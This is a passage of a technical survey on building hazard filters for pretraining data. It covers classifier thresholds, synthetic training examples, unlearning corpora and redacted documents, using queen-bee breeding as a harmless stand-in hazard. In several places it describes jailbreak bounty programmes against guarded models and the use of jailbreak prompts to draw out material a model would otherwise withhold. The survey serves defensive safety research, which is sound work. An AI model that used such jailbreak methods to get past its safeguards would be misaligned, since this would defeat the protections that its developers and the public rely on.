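A classifier may partly correct for a high share of "remove" labels in its training set if that set includes documents from the corpus. In the training set of O'Brien and colleagues, 34% of all documents but only 11% of the web pages are labelled "remove", and a classifier that can tell a web page from a paper can learn a separate base rate for each. There is some sign that theirs did. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If Llama would have labelled 11% of those "remove", the filter should remove about 0.9% of the pretraining documents, and with a classifier threshold of 0.5 it removed 0.94%. This match does not show that either Llama's labels or the classifier's are correct, because the classifier learned from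 Llama's.

### Long documents

ModernBERT can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This rule makes sense because one dangerous chapter is enough to make a book dangerous, but each additional chunk adds another chance of a false alarm.

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors on different chunks are independent, a harmless document with *n* chunks has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ probability of being removed from the corpus. For ten chunks that is 9.6%, and for fifty it is 39%. Real errors are not independent, because the chunks of a document share a subject and an author. If the classifier made the same mistake on every chunk of a document, the rate would stay at 1% regardless of length. The true rate for ten chunks is probably between 1% and 9.6%, and a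 builder can measure it by testing the classifier on whole documents of different lengths.

A test on short documents would miss this problem. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of abstracts may remove a far larger share of theses, review articles and textbooks, which are some of the most useful documents in a corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining documents average about 1,200 tokens, so most of them fit in one chunk and the effect on the number of documents removed is probably small, though the effect on the amount of text removed could be larger. Their blocklist has a similar bias because it requires two terms anywhere in a document, and long documents are more likely to contain them.

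A builder can lower the false-alarm rate by setting a higher threshold for longer documents. To keep the rate for ten independent chunks at 1%, the rate per chunk has to be about 0.1%. Averaging the chunk scores would also reduce false alarms, but the filter could then miss a dangerous chapter in a long and otherwise harmless book. Removing only the flagged chunk would keep the rest of the document, but might leave related material on either side.

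The same arithmetic applies when a pipeline combines several classifiers and acts on a document if any of them flags it. *FLUX* (2026), a study of filters that select high-quality text, gives an example. The DCLM project kept documents that scored above 0.018112 on its quality classifier. *FLUX* added another classifier and kept documents that passed either one, so it had to raise the DCLM threshold to 0.025119 to make room for the documents that the new classifier let in. A builder who copies a threshold from a published filter into a different pipeline therefore cannot expect the published results.

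### Choosing a threshold by F1

Builders often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, which they can find with only a labelled test set. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the scores are calibrated, this threshold is half of the classifier's highest achievable F1. A classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 should therefore flag everything that scores above 0.4. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

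Under this rule, whether a filter should remove a document depends on what else is in the collection, because the best F1 depends on all the documents. It is hard to see why a document should become safer because a corpus contains more dangerous ones. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of belonging to the target class. If every other item has a lower probability, maximising F1 means flagging the item. If there are many other items, all with a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to two thirds, the threshold is about one third, and the item is not flagged.

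A worse problem arises when the classifier is useless. Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. On a balanced set this gives an F1 of 0.67, which can look respectable. Flagging everything is also a useful baseline for judging the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues. The blocklist's F1 on the test with web pages is 0.61, and flagging every document would score 0.53.

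A developer can set the threshold without F1 by deciding how much worse it is to miss a hazardous document than to lose a harmless one, though agreeing on that ratio is difficult. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the filter should remove any document whose probability of being hazardous is above 1%. This threshold depends only on the ratio, so it stays the same whatever else is in the corpus, but the scores still have to be calibrated for that corpus.

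### Choosing a threshold by how much to remove

O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing corpus. They say they designed their filters to err on the side of removing too much, and they did little further tuning because they wanted to avoid overfitting.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
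| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

A removal budget of this kind is practical because the builder can set it without any hazardous documents and knows in advance how much text the filter will remove. It also works with badly calibrated scores, as long as they rank the documents in roughly the right order. If the scores of O'Brien and colleagues were calibrated, a threshold of 0.0105 would mean being willing to remove up to 94 harmless documents to catch one more relevant one. About 2.6 million annealing documents scored between 0.0105 and 0.5.

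But a 5% budget does not show how many hazardous documents are left. It may be far too much for court records and too little for virology papers. The argument for a generous budget is that removing harmless text seems to do little damage. In a blog post on the work, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data had so little effect on most benchmarks. They say they came to see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much.

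*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support from a different subject, the removal of discussion of AI from a corpus. Its researchers also preferred recall to precision. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage, yet the finished models did about as well as others on tests of general ability. Even so, the researchers think this kind of filter is probably unsuitable for training commercial models. Broad tests can easily miss a loss in one subject. If most of the harmless documents a filter removes are about public health, a model could become much worse at public health while its average score hardly changed.

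A builder can check whether a filter is removing the right documents by reading a sample of what it removed. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) does this for decontamination, which means removing training items that are too similar to test questions. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removed items in the sample (88%) were false removals. The share generally fell at higher thresholds, but it rose from 20% to 25% between 0.95 and 0.98. The samples were small, and the researchers warn against treating the 88% as the rate for the whole dataset.

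For a hazard filter, this check requires someone to read the documents most likely to be dangerous. It also measures only precision. In the corpus of a million documents, the filter with 98% recall leaves 20 hazardous documents among 919,100 others, or about one in 46,000. No one will find those by reading a random sample, which is one reason builders rely on stand-ins to estimate recall.

### Training models on the result

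The most direct way to judge a threshold is to train a language model on the filtered text and test it on the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for different combinations of the two filtering stages, using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens each. Using the blocklist alone is stricter, because it also removes the documents that the classifier might have kept.

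| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio Robust | WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
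| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lower the Verified Cloze score to about 25%, which is what a model would get by guessing. With 1,076 questions, chance alone can move this score by about 2.6 points either way, so the differences between the filters mean little. On the Robust questions, where the model sees the answer options, the filters remove between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

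Filtering has little effect on the general scores. The apparent improvement in three of the four filtered models comes largely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which one model gained seven points. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models average between 58.3% and 59.2%, against 59.0% for the unfiltered one. Replacing the removed text with harmless science may have protected the scores as much as the filter's accuracy did. In the annealing corpus, the replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved.

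O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP only because the filter had removed exam-style text. They gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the Robust questions, and the gap between them remained. LAMBADA scores rose by eight to ten points in both models, which is another reason to give that test little weight.

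These experiments compare ways of combining the stages but provide much less evidence about the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model that used the 0.5 threshold throughout, but they published no scores for it. Those scores could have shown whether removing 0.94% of the pretraining documents works as well as removing 8.42%. If it does, most of the harmless text removed from the other models' training data did not need to be removed. *DETER* leaves a similar gap because it did not systematically vary the quality of its classifier either.

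Cost is the obvious obstacle to testing many thresholds. Training one of these models took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. Testing ten thresholds would take ten such runs, plus several more to measure how much the results vary by chance. A developer can train smaller models instead, but then has to assume that the best threshold does not change with model size.

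Testing a trained model also measures the filter's recall only on material the test questions cover. O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filters must have high recall because WMDP scores fell nearly to chance. The drop is reasonable evidence that the filters removed most of what teaches a model to answer WMDP questions. But the forget corpus includes papers that the question writers used, so the filter was trained partly on the sources behind the questions.

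The conference version of the paper contains one experiment on the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues took the 80,000 annealing documents with the highest classifier scores and trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 150 million tokens of them. They repeated this with the same amount of text from the forget papers. Both models learned more of the WMDP answers from the forget papers, especially in the cloze format. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, given where the questions came from. The result also suggests that a high classifier score indicates resemblance to the forget papers more reliably than it indicates how much a model can learn from a document. The researchers expect the gap would narrow for an attacker who had everything the filter removed.

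## Generating near-hazard examples with a language model

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing papers. A model can also write examples from scratch, given only a description of what the filter should catch. The filter's builder then doesn't have to collect hazardous documents, and can ask for kinds of text that the published literature lacks, such as forum posts, badly spelled notes or manuals in Portuguese.

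### From written rules to a trained classifier

The best-tested classifiers of this kind guard conversations with a finished model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Their method has seven steps:

1. **Write the rules.** The researchers list categories of forbidden and allowed content in plain language and call the result a constitution. Their published example concerns chemical weapons. It has one set of forbidden categories and three sets of allowed ones: harmless chemistry (the chemistry of baking), harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry (making a fake ID) and harmless requests that have nothing to do with it either (planning a workout).
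2. **Generate prompts.** A helpful-only model, which is a version trained to answer requests without refusing harmful ones, writes questions that cover the categories.
3. **Generate answers.** The helpful-only model writes harmful and harmless answers to the questions.
4. **Remove refusals.** Another prompted model finds and discards any refusals that slipped in.
5. **Augment.** Programs and models translate the examples, paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks and combine these changes, keeping the meaning the same.
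6. **Add benign text.** The researchers mix in a pool of harmless conversations, which they collected from contractors instead of from users.
7. **Train.** One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second reads the answer as the model writes it, and estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from the allowed categories improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included the benign pool. This is probably because a classifier trained without those examples gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, which lets more harmful requests through. Leaving out any one of the three allowed sets also hurt performance, especially for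 the classifier that reads answers.

### How well the classifiers worked

To test a prototype filter, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail a helpful-only model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

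The researchers then trained a more practical version on the chemical-weapons rules, with a longer list of allowed categories and more augmentation. It blocked over 95% of automatically built jailbreak attempts that used tricks absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. However, nobody ran a bounty programme against this version.

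A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor with a substantially different architecture. The training data changed very little and still came from the earlier synthetic method. A classifier now evaluates each answer together with its prompt. A probe that uses the guarded model's internal signals and very little compute screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Replacing the probe's yes-or-no training labels with another classifier's probabilities made little difference, and about a quarter of the data was enough to train it.

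The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability, meaning a jailbreak that worked on more than five of eight questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would have found three or four in the new system, so chance could explain much of the difference. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training data that looks more like real traffic and synthetic examples that target the boundary between harmful and harmless.

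These results are good evidence that a classifier trained largely on generated examples can catch attacks that people write. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. The later training data may not be entirely synthetic, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on people whose attacks "were never used for classifier training", which implies that other people's attacks were.

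### From conversations to documents

The bounty results do not show how well such a classifier would filter a pretraining corpus, though Chen and colleagues have applied a classifier to pretraining documents.

The classifier that reads answers trains on a language model's answers and then screens a language model's answers, so the generator's stylistic patterns appear in both training and use. But most documents in a corpus were written by people, so a classifier that relied on those patterns might do well on conversations and badly on documents.

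A corpus also contains far more technical writing than ordinary conversations do. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, but a corpus filter needs a small one.

Rules written for conversation filters also need rewriting before they are used on documents. A conversation usually reveals what the user wants, and builders of conversation filters rely on this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a filter whose rules protect legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. In a corpus, a history article that includes a complete working method could teach a model as much as a manual would. A document filter's rules should therefore depend mostly on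 what a reader could learn from the text rather than on the author's purpose.

### Textbooks written from the name of a subject

Two groups have generated documents instead of conversations, though for unlearning rather than filtering. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, wanted to replace WMDP's expert-built forget corpora with text that needs no experts. Their method takes only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity":

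1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists ten subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to PhD students. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each point, 4,000 in all.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest. (The published samples run to several sentences each, so the pieces are probably closer to paragraphs.)

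Zhu and colleagues compared the result with WMDP's corpora and two cheaper alternatives. The keyword baseline is 20,000 facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given the subject's name and subdomains. The filtering baseline is real text selected from existing collections. They ran each corpus through three unlearning methods on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and calculated a utility score:

utility = ½ × (percentage fall in WMDP accuracy) − ½ × (average percentage fall in general test scores)

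For instance, one method using WMDP's biology corpus cut Mistral's WMDP accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative fall of 54%. It also cut Mistral's general scores by 5.2%, for a utility of 24.5. The averages over all six combinations follow.

| Forget corpus | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's expert corpus | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Generated textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Filtered real text | 14.5 | 7.4 |
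| Generated keyword facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |

WMDP's expert corpus did better than the textbook in four of the six cybersecurity combinations and five of the six biology ones. The textbook has the higher average on cybersecurity only because of one combination, in which WMDP's corpus cut Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics from 50% to 4%. Without that combination, the averages are 17.6 for WMDP and 16.8 for the textbook. The textbook therefore came fairly close to the expert corpus, and it took almost no human effort to produce.

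The comparison with filtered text is less informative, because that baseline targeted broader subjects. Its biology text came from a search for "Biology" and its cybersecurity text from a search for "Computer Science". Unlearning all of computer science is bound to damage a model more than unlearning cybersecurity. A filter aimed at the narrower subjects might have produced a much better corpus.

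### Distance from the subject

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Domains to Instances* that the model that will later be trained to forget the material should generate the examples, since its text will match what it has learned. Their system, BiForget, prompts that model for topics within the subject and then for short passages about each one, stopping when new passages no longer add variety. It then uses jailbreak prompts to draw out material the model would not otherwise produce, and collects question-and-answer pairs the model seems to have memorised.

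They also measure how close a corpus is to its subject. A program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It takes the passages closest to the subject's name, flattens the embeddings into two dimensions and measures the distance from the passages' central point to the name. The table gives this distance for the biology corpora, along with cosine similarity, which is calculated without flattening and is higher for closer texts. The last column gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, averaged over three methods. Its accuracy before unlearning was 71%.

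| Forget corpus | Distance | Cosine similarity | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiForget | 19.9 | 0.77 | 26.8% |
| Generated textbook | 29.7 | 0.69 | 50.8% |
| Filtered real text | 37.0 | 0.52 | 62.1% |
| Generated keyword facts | 44.1 | 0.68 | 66.1% |
| WMDP's expert corpus | 44.4 | 0.52 | 30.9% |

Distance from the word "biosecurity" predicts the unlearning results perfectly for every corpus except the expert one, which is the farthest from the word but comes second in unlearning. Its distance makes sense, because virologists writing for each other have little reason to use the word. The measure scores text by its similarity to the subject's name. A builder wants text that resembles hazardous documents, so measuring the distance to a set of adjacent papers would probably be more useful. The flattened distances are also unstable. BiForget's had a standard deviation of 9.4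 over five runs, about as large as its lead over the textbook.

BiForget did less well on cybersecurity, where WMDP's corpus gave the lowest accuracy with all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the generator's weaker knowledge of the subject, which made its text less representative. Before unlearning, the generator scored only 47% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

Both studies are only indirectly relevant to filters. A forget corpus can help remove knowledge from a trained model even if it covers that knowledge only in general terms, whereas a filter has to distinguish text on the subject from text outside it. One sample from Zhu and colleagues' biosecurity textbook explains that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures. A few such passages may do little harm in unlearning, but a filter trained to remove them could start removing articles about tea. Zhu and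 colleagues also used Wikipedia articles as the retain corpus for both hazards. A filter trained on the textbook and these articles could separate them by tone, without learning anything about biosecurity.

### A worked pair

Suppose again that breeding queen bees is the hazard. The builder starts with a rule:

- *Remove* text that would help a reader raise queen bees.
- *Keep* text about queens, larvae and hives that would not help, including history, news, school biology and sales of equipment.

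The builder divides the forbidden part into topics, such as choosing larvae, moving them, preparing the colony that will feed them, and timing. Combining these four topics with five forms of writing and three levels of expertise gives 60 combinations. One combination is a forum post by a hobbyist about moving larvae. For each combination, the generator writes pairs of examples, starting with a "remove" example and following it with a "keep" example in the same form that uses as many of the same terms as possible. Writing 50 pairs for each combination would make 3,000 pairs.

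| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Remove | Pick larvae less than a day old. Slide the grafting tool under each one from the back, set it in the cell cup the same way up, and get the bar into a queenless colony before they dry out. |
| Keep | Found Dad's grafting tool in the shed, with a bar of cell cups and a photo of the queenless colony he lost in 1987. He could talk about larvae all through dinner. Is any of it worth selling? |

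The second text is a hard negative, a harmless example that is easy to mistake for a harmful one. Both posts mention larvae, a grafting tool, cell cups, a bar and a queenless colony, so a keyword filter would classify them the same way. To separate them, a classifier has to detect that only the first explains how to do something.

Language models tend to write harmless examples that are too easy to tell from harmful ones. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, banned openings such as "Explain security measures to prevent..." because models recognise these as safe and almost never refuse them. Models refused harmless prompts with ambiguous framing and the same sensitive keywords about 18–20% of the time.

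A negative example can also be too similar to the hazardous material. Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new jailbreaks to generate extra training data, but left that data out of their later classifiers because the supposedly benign examples resembled the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable. Similarly, a magazine profile of a beekeeper might mention in passing that the larvae have to be less than a day old. It's unclear whether the rule covers this, so the builder should either make the rule more precise or drop the example.

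One way to find such cases is to give a second model the rule and the text, without the intended label, and set aside any example where its label differs from the intended one. Somebody should read these examples before deleting them, since many will be good hard negatives that the second model got wrong. The builder can then translate or paraphrase the remaining pairs, applying the same change to both texts so that the language or form doesn't give away the label.

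### Too little variety

A generator asked for a thousand forum posts may repeat the same twenty with different names. The loss of variety is greatest for the rarest kinds of text. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained on generated text gradually lost the ability to represent unlikely events. A filter trained on such text may recognise typical manuals but miss unusual ones.

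Zhu and colleagues measured how much the texts repeat one another with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more phrases. Asking directly for chapters on biosecurity, without subdomains, audiences or bullet points, raised Self-BLEU from 0.76 to 0.93 and lowered average utility from 17.8 to 14.2. In cybersecurity, Self-BLEU rose from 0.81 to 0.93, but utility hardly changed. Variety doesn't guarantee a good corpus either. WMDP's expert biology papers are the least varied of the five corpora by Xu and colleagues' embedding-based measure.

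Randomly changing the instructions can make the generated examples more varied. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) started with 50,000 topics, added random requests such as spelling errors or a formal academic tone, and generated examples with three different models.

Self-BLEU and embedding measures can't reveal that a topic is missing. A better check is to leave one category out of training and test the filter on it. In the beekeeping example, the builder would leave out timing, train on the other three topics and test on timing, then do the same for each of the other topics. If recall is 95% on the topics used in training and 60% on the one left out, the filter will probably miss real documents on topics that the rules leave out.

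### Refusals in the hazard class

Most commercial models refuse to write hazardous text. If a program labels every response according to the prompt, without checking the text, refusals end up in the "remove" class and the filter learns to treat them as hazards. It may then remove articles that quote a chatbot's refusal. The refusals also inflate the filter's test results. Suppose that 30% of the "remove" examples in the test set are refusals, and the filter catches all of them but only 80% of the rest. Its measured recall will be 86% instead of 80%.

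Using a helpful-only model reduces the problem, but Sharma and colleagues found that even these models sometimes refuse or wander off the subject, and they recommend filtering out both kinds of response. Partial refusals are harder to spot. For example, a model may agree to write a manual and then produce three paragraphs on the importance of consulting an expert. A builder can check for both full and partial refusals by asking a second model whether each "remove" example contains what the rule forbids. It also helps to run the finished filter on a few hundred refusals about harmless matters, such as a chatbot declining to predict football results, which should all score low.

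### False technical content

Generated text can be fluent but wrong. For example, a generated guide to breeding queen bees might recommend three-day-old larvae, which produce poor queens. A few random mistakes like this probably do little damage in a filter's training data, because a document with the wrong larval age looks almost the same as one with the right age.

Consistent mistakes are worse because the filter can learn them. If the generator doesn't know the term "cell cup" and always writes "wax thimble", the filter will learn a word that real breeders never use. If the generator knows only general information about a subject, the filter may learn to recognise that instead of usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when grading answers, since their automatic scoring sometimes failed to separate general information from specific, actionable detail.

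Checking the vocabulary of the generated examples is safer than asking an expert to correct them, which would fix the errors but also turn harmless nonsense into working instructions. The builder compares the technical terms in the examples with those in adjacent papers and looks for terms that are common in one set and absent from the other. "Wax thimble" would stand out. The builder can also test the generator's knowledge with questions like those in WMDP and distrust its examples in subjects where it scores badly. A high score is less conclusive, because a model that knows the facts may still leave them out.

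### The generator's style

Perhaps the most troublesome fault is that a filter can learn the generator's writing style instead of the subject matter. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) gives an example from a different task, deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers hid the first sentence, which should have made the task impossible. A classifier trained on human-written examples still got 72% right on other human-written examples and 88% on examples from GPT-4, because the wording of the second sentence hinted at the answer. In some of the generated sets, for instance, the word "There" was a clue.

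Using several generators may not be enough to prevent this. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so sentences from different models seem to share some clues.

A more direct remedy is to have the same model write both classes. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents, researchers had 74 open models each write risky examples together with matching harmless ones. Which model wrote a text is then a weak clue to its label. But a model may still write its two classes in different styles. In the beekeeping pair, for example, the "remove" text is written as instructions and the "keep" text as a story.

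To measure how well style alone predicts the label, the builder can train a second classifier on texts whose nouns, verbs and adjectives have been replaced with neutral placeholders. This leaves punctuation, sentence length and small words such as "the" and "before". On a balanced test set of 1,000 texts, a classifier that guesses at random should get between about 47% and 53% right. If the style classifier gets 75%, the filter could be using the same clues. Some of this difference also exists in real texts, since manuals contain more instructions than family stories do. The builder can weaken the link between style and label by adding "keep" examples written as instructions, such as a guide to building a hive box, and "remove" examples written as stories, such as a breeder's diary that includes all the details.

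*UNMASK* (2026) describes a more targeted check. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that the task does not require, each with a small program that detects it. Another model then edits texts to test whether the classifier relies on these patterns. For example, if changing "Pick larvae" to "I pick larvae" makes a post's score drop sharply, the filter is relying on the imperative form.

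In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected a model trained on generated examples to rely more heavily on a known shortcut, but found that it didn't. However, they tested only one model on one language task, and that model already used the shortcut. A filter may pick up a new shortcut from the model that generates its training examples.

Adding benign human-written text can reintroduce the problem even when the generated pairs match perfectly. Suppose a training set has 10,000 generated "remove" examples, 10,000 generated "keep" examples and 80,000 human-written "keep" documents. Half of the generated texts are hazardous, but none of the human-written ones are. A classifier that can distinguish generated from human-written text will do well in training by giving every human-written document a low score. It would then miss most of the hazardous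 documents in a real corpus, because people wrote them.

Adding human-written "remove" examples breaks this link, and adjacent papers are the obvious source. The builder can also use adjacent papers that were left out of the filter's training data to test the filter, by scoring them, having the generator paraphrase them, and scoring the paraphrases. If the paraphrases score much higher than the originals, the filter is responding to the generator's writing style.

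## Working from redacted documents and descriptions of restricted knowledge

A government agency or a laboratory may hold exactly the documents that a filter ought to catch and be unable to hand them over. Its experts can still share something. They can delete the dangerous particulars, replace them with invented ones, or keep the documents and pass on a list of warning signs. The following paragraph comes from an imaginary manual on breeding queen bees, which again plays the part of the hazard:

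> Take larvae less than a day old from a strong colony. Graft 30 of them into cell cups and hang the bar in a queenless colony. Ten days after grafting, move the sealed cells to mating hives.

Suppose the experts consider the ages, quantities and timing dangerous, along with the kind of colony that receives the larvae.

| Operation | Result | What a filter could still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Take larvae [REDACTED] old from a strong colony. Graft [REDACTED] of them into cell cups and hang the bar in a [REDACTED] colony. [REDACTED] after grafting, move the sealed cells to mating hives. | "Larvae", "graft", "cell cups", "sealed cells", "mating hives", the instructions as a form, and the redaction marks |
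| Replacement | Take larvae about four days old from a strong colony. Graft 400 of them into cell cups and hang the bar in a newly swarmed colony. Two days after grafting, move the sealed cells to mating hives. | The same words and form, with false details where the true ones were |
| Summary | Warning signs: the text gives an age for grafting larvae, describes the colony that should receive them, or sets a timetable for moving the cells. | None of the manual's sentences, so the builder has to find or generate examples that fit the signs |

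Redacting a manual by deletion or replacement keeps most of its vocabulary. A summary loses that vocabulary, but a one-page summary of warning signs can cover many manuals without any of them being shared outside the institution that holds them.

None of these operations is perfectly safe. Blanks show a reader which details matter, and a list of warning signs does so explicitly. Replacement hides where the sensitive details were, but any true detail the redactor misses stays in the text, and programs miss many. Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, tested five systems that replace the names of people, places and organisations. The best left 10% of the names in place, and the worst left 76%.

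A redacted document could also help someone find the original if it is on the open web. In *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) hid the identifiers in 3,500 hospital notes and counted the words each altered note shared with every original. The correct original shared the most words every time, and the result was the same when they masked the numbers instead. Redaction therefore protects a document only from people who have no access to the original.

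### What a filter learns without the particulars

The main difficulty is that the deleted details may be what made the document dangerous. Suppose a magazine article describes how breeders graft larvae into cups, without giving ages or dates, and the filter's builder wants to keep it. Once the details are deleted, the manual contains little that the article does not. A filter trained to remove the manual and keep the article can distinguish them by almost nothing except style, and it will probably flag anything about grafting.

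Leaving the "keep" documents unredacted can make this worse. If ages and quantities appear only in "keep" documents, the filter may learn that figures indicate safety. A real manual, which is full of figures, would then score as less hazardous than its redacted version.

The effect of redacting training text depends on the task. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues altered the training text for six medical language tasks and tested every model on unaltered text. Hiding names and other identifiers changed the results by less than 2% in either direction. Masking every number changed them by less than 1% on five of the tasks but lowered them by 5.1% on the sixth, which involved picking out details of patients' medication, such as dosages.

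A hazard filter could resemble either group. One of the five tasks was to determine from a whole hospital record whether the patient smoked, and a record contains many clues to that besides numbers. A filter that scores whole documents can likewise use everything the redactor left in. But if only a quantity distinguishes a dangerous document from a harmless one, the filter needs the numbers as much as the medication model did.

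### False cues from blanks and replacements

Models readily learn redaction marks. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, further trained several language models on two million hospital notes in which bracketed markers stood for names, dates and other identifiers. When they had one of these models fill in a doctor's hidden surname, it produced an asterisk, which was part of a marker. A copy trained on the same notes with invented names produced "Jones".

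If a redaction mark appears only in the training documents labeled "remove", a filter can learn to predict the label from the mark. The filter could then get a perfect score on redacted test documents but miss the real ones, which have no marks. It might also remove declassified records and court filings because they contain redaction marks.

The builder can reduce this problem by redacting the "keep" documents in the same way, though the number and position of the blanks may still differ between the two classes. Such traces can be informative. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022) gives examples in which models used punctuation and the number of words to identify the person a document was about, even with at least 95% of its words masked.

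The choice of blank also matters. *Closing the Gap* (2020), a study of medical text, uses a different placeholder for each type of identifier. This keeps more information than a single blank would, and makes the text more uniform than invented names would. In the bee manual, "[AGE]" would show that the author gives an age, which may be all the filter needs. A builder could also run the same masking program on every document in the corpus just before the filter scores it, so that real manuals contain the same blanks as the redacted ones. This would work for numbers, which a program can find easily, but not for details such as the choice of a queenless colony, which only an expert would recognise as important.

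Replacement removes the visible marks but leaves subtler ones. Yermilov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell news articles with replaced names from the originals. Its F1 was between 0.97 and 0.999 when simpler systems had made the replacements, and 0.75 when large language models had. The language models chose names that fitted the context better, while the simpler systems could produce a US president who never existed. A hazard filter could pick up similar inconsistencies, such as a manual in which the cells are ready to move before the bees have sealed them.

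It is also unclear whether replacing identifiers with invented details produces better models than leaving blanks. Landes and colleagues compared the two methods in four pairs of models, then trained all the models to find identifiers in another set of notes. Each method did better in two pairs, and every difference in F1 (averaged over the types of identifier) was below 0.4 percentage points. The second round of training may have reduced the differences, since all the models learned the final task from the same notes.

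### Evidence from medical records

As far as their developers disclose, none of the hazard filters discussed so far was trained on redacted weapons documents. The closest precedent with measured results comes from hospitals, which have to remove names, dates and other identifiers before they share patients' notes. They often use a tagger, a program that marks identifiers in text. Training one requires notes that still contain identifiers, which hospitals cannot share, so researchers have trained taggers on notes with invented identifiers.

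MITRE's open-source tagger, *MIST*, can replace the personal identifiers it finds with either fillers such as "[NAME]" or realistic invented identifiers. *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification* (Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2010) tested it on the records of more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, including laboratory reports, medication orders and discharge summaries. The researchers made a second version of the records with invented identifiers, then trained the tagger on each version and tested it on both.

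| Training records | Test records | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.960 | 99.0% |
| Invented identifiers | Invented identifiers | 0.980 | 99.8% |
| Real | Invented identifiers | 0.862 | 98.9% |
| Invented identifiers | Real | 0.728 | 94.2% |

Someone who built a tagger with only the altered records would have measured an F1 of 0.980 but got 0.728 in use. The drop looks smaller in the accuracy figures because most words in a record are not identifiers, and leaving them unmarked counts as correct. Yeniterzi and colleagues explain that replacing identifiers makes the records more regular and so less realistic. A program may, for instance, write every invented date in the same format, while doctors use many formats.

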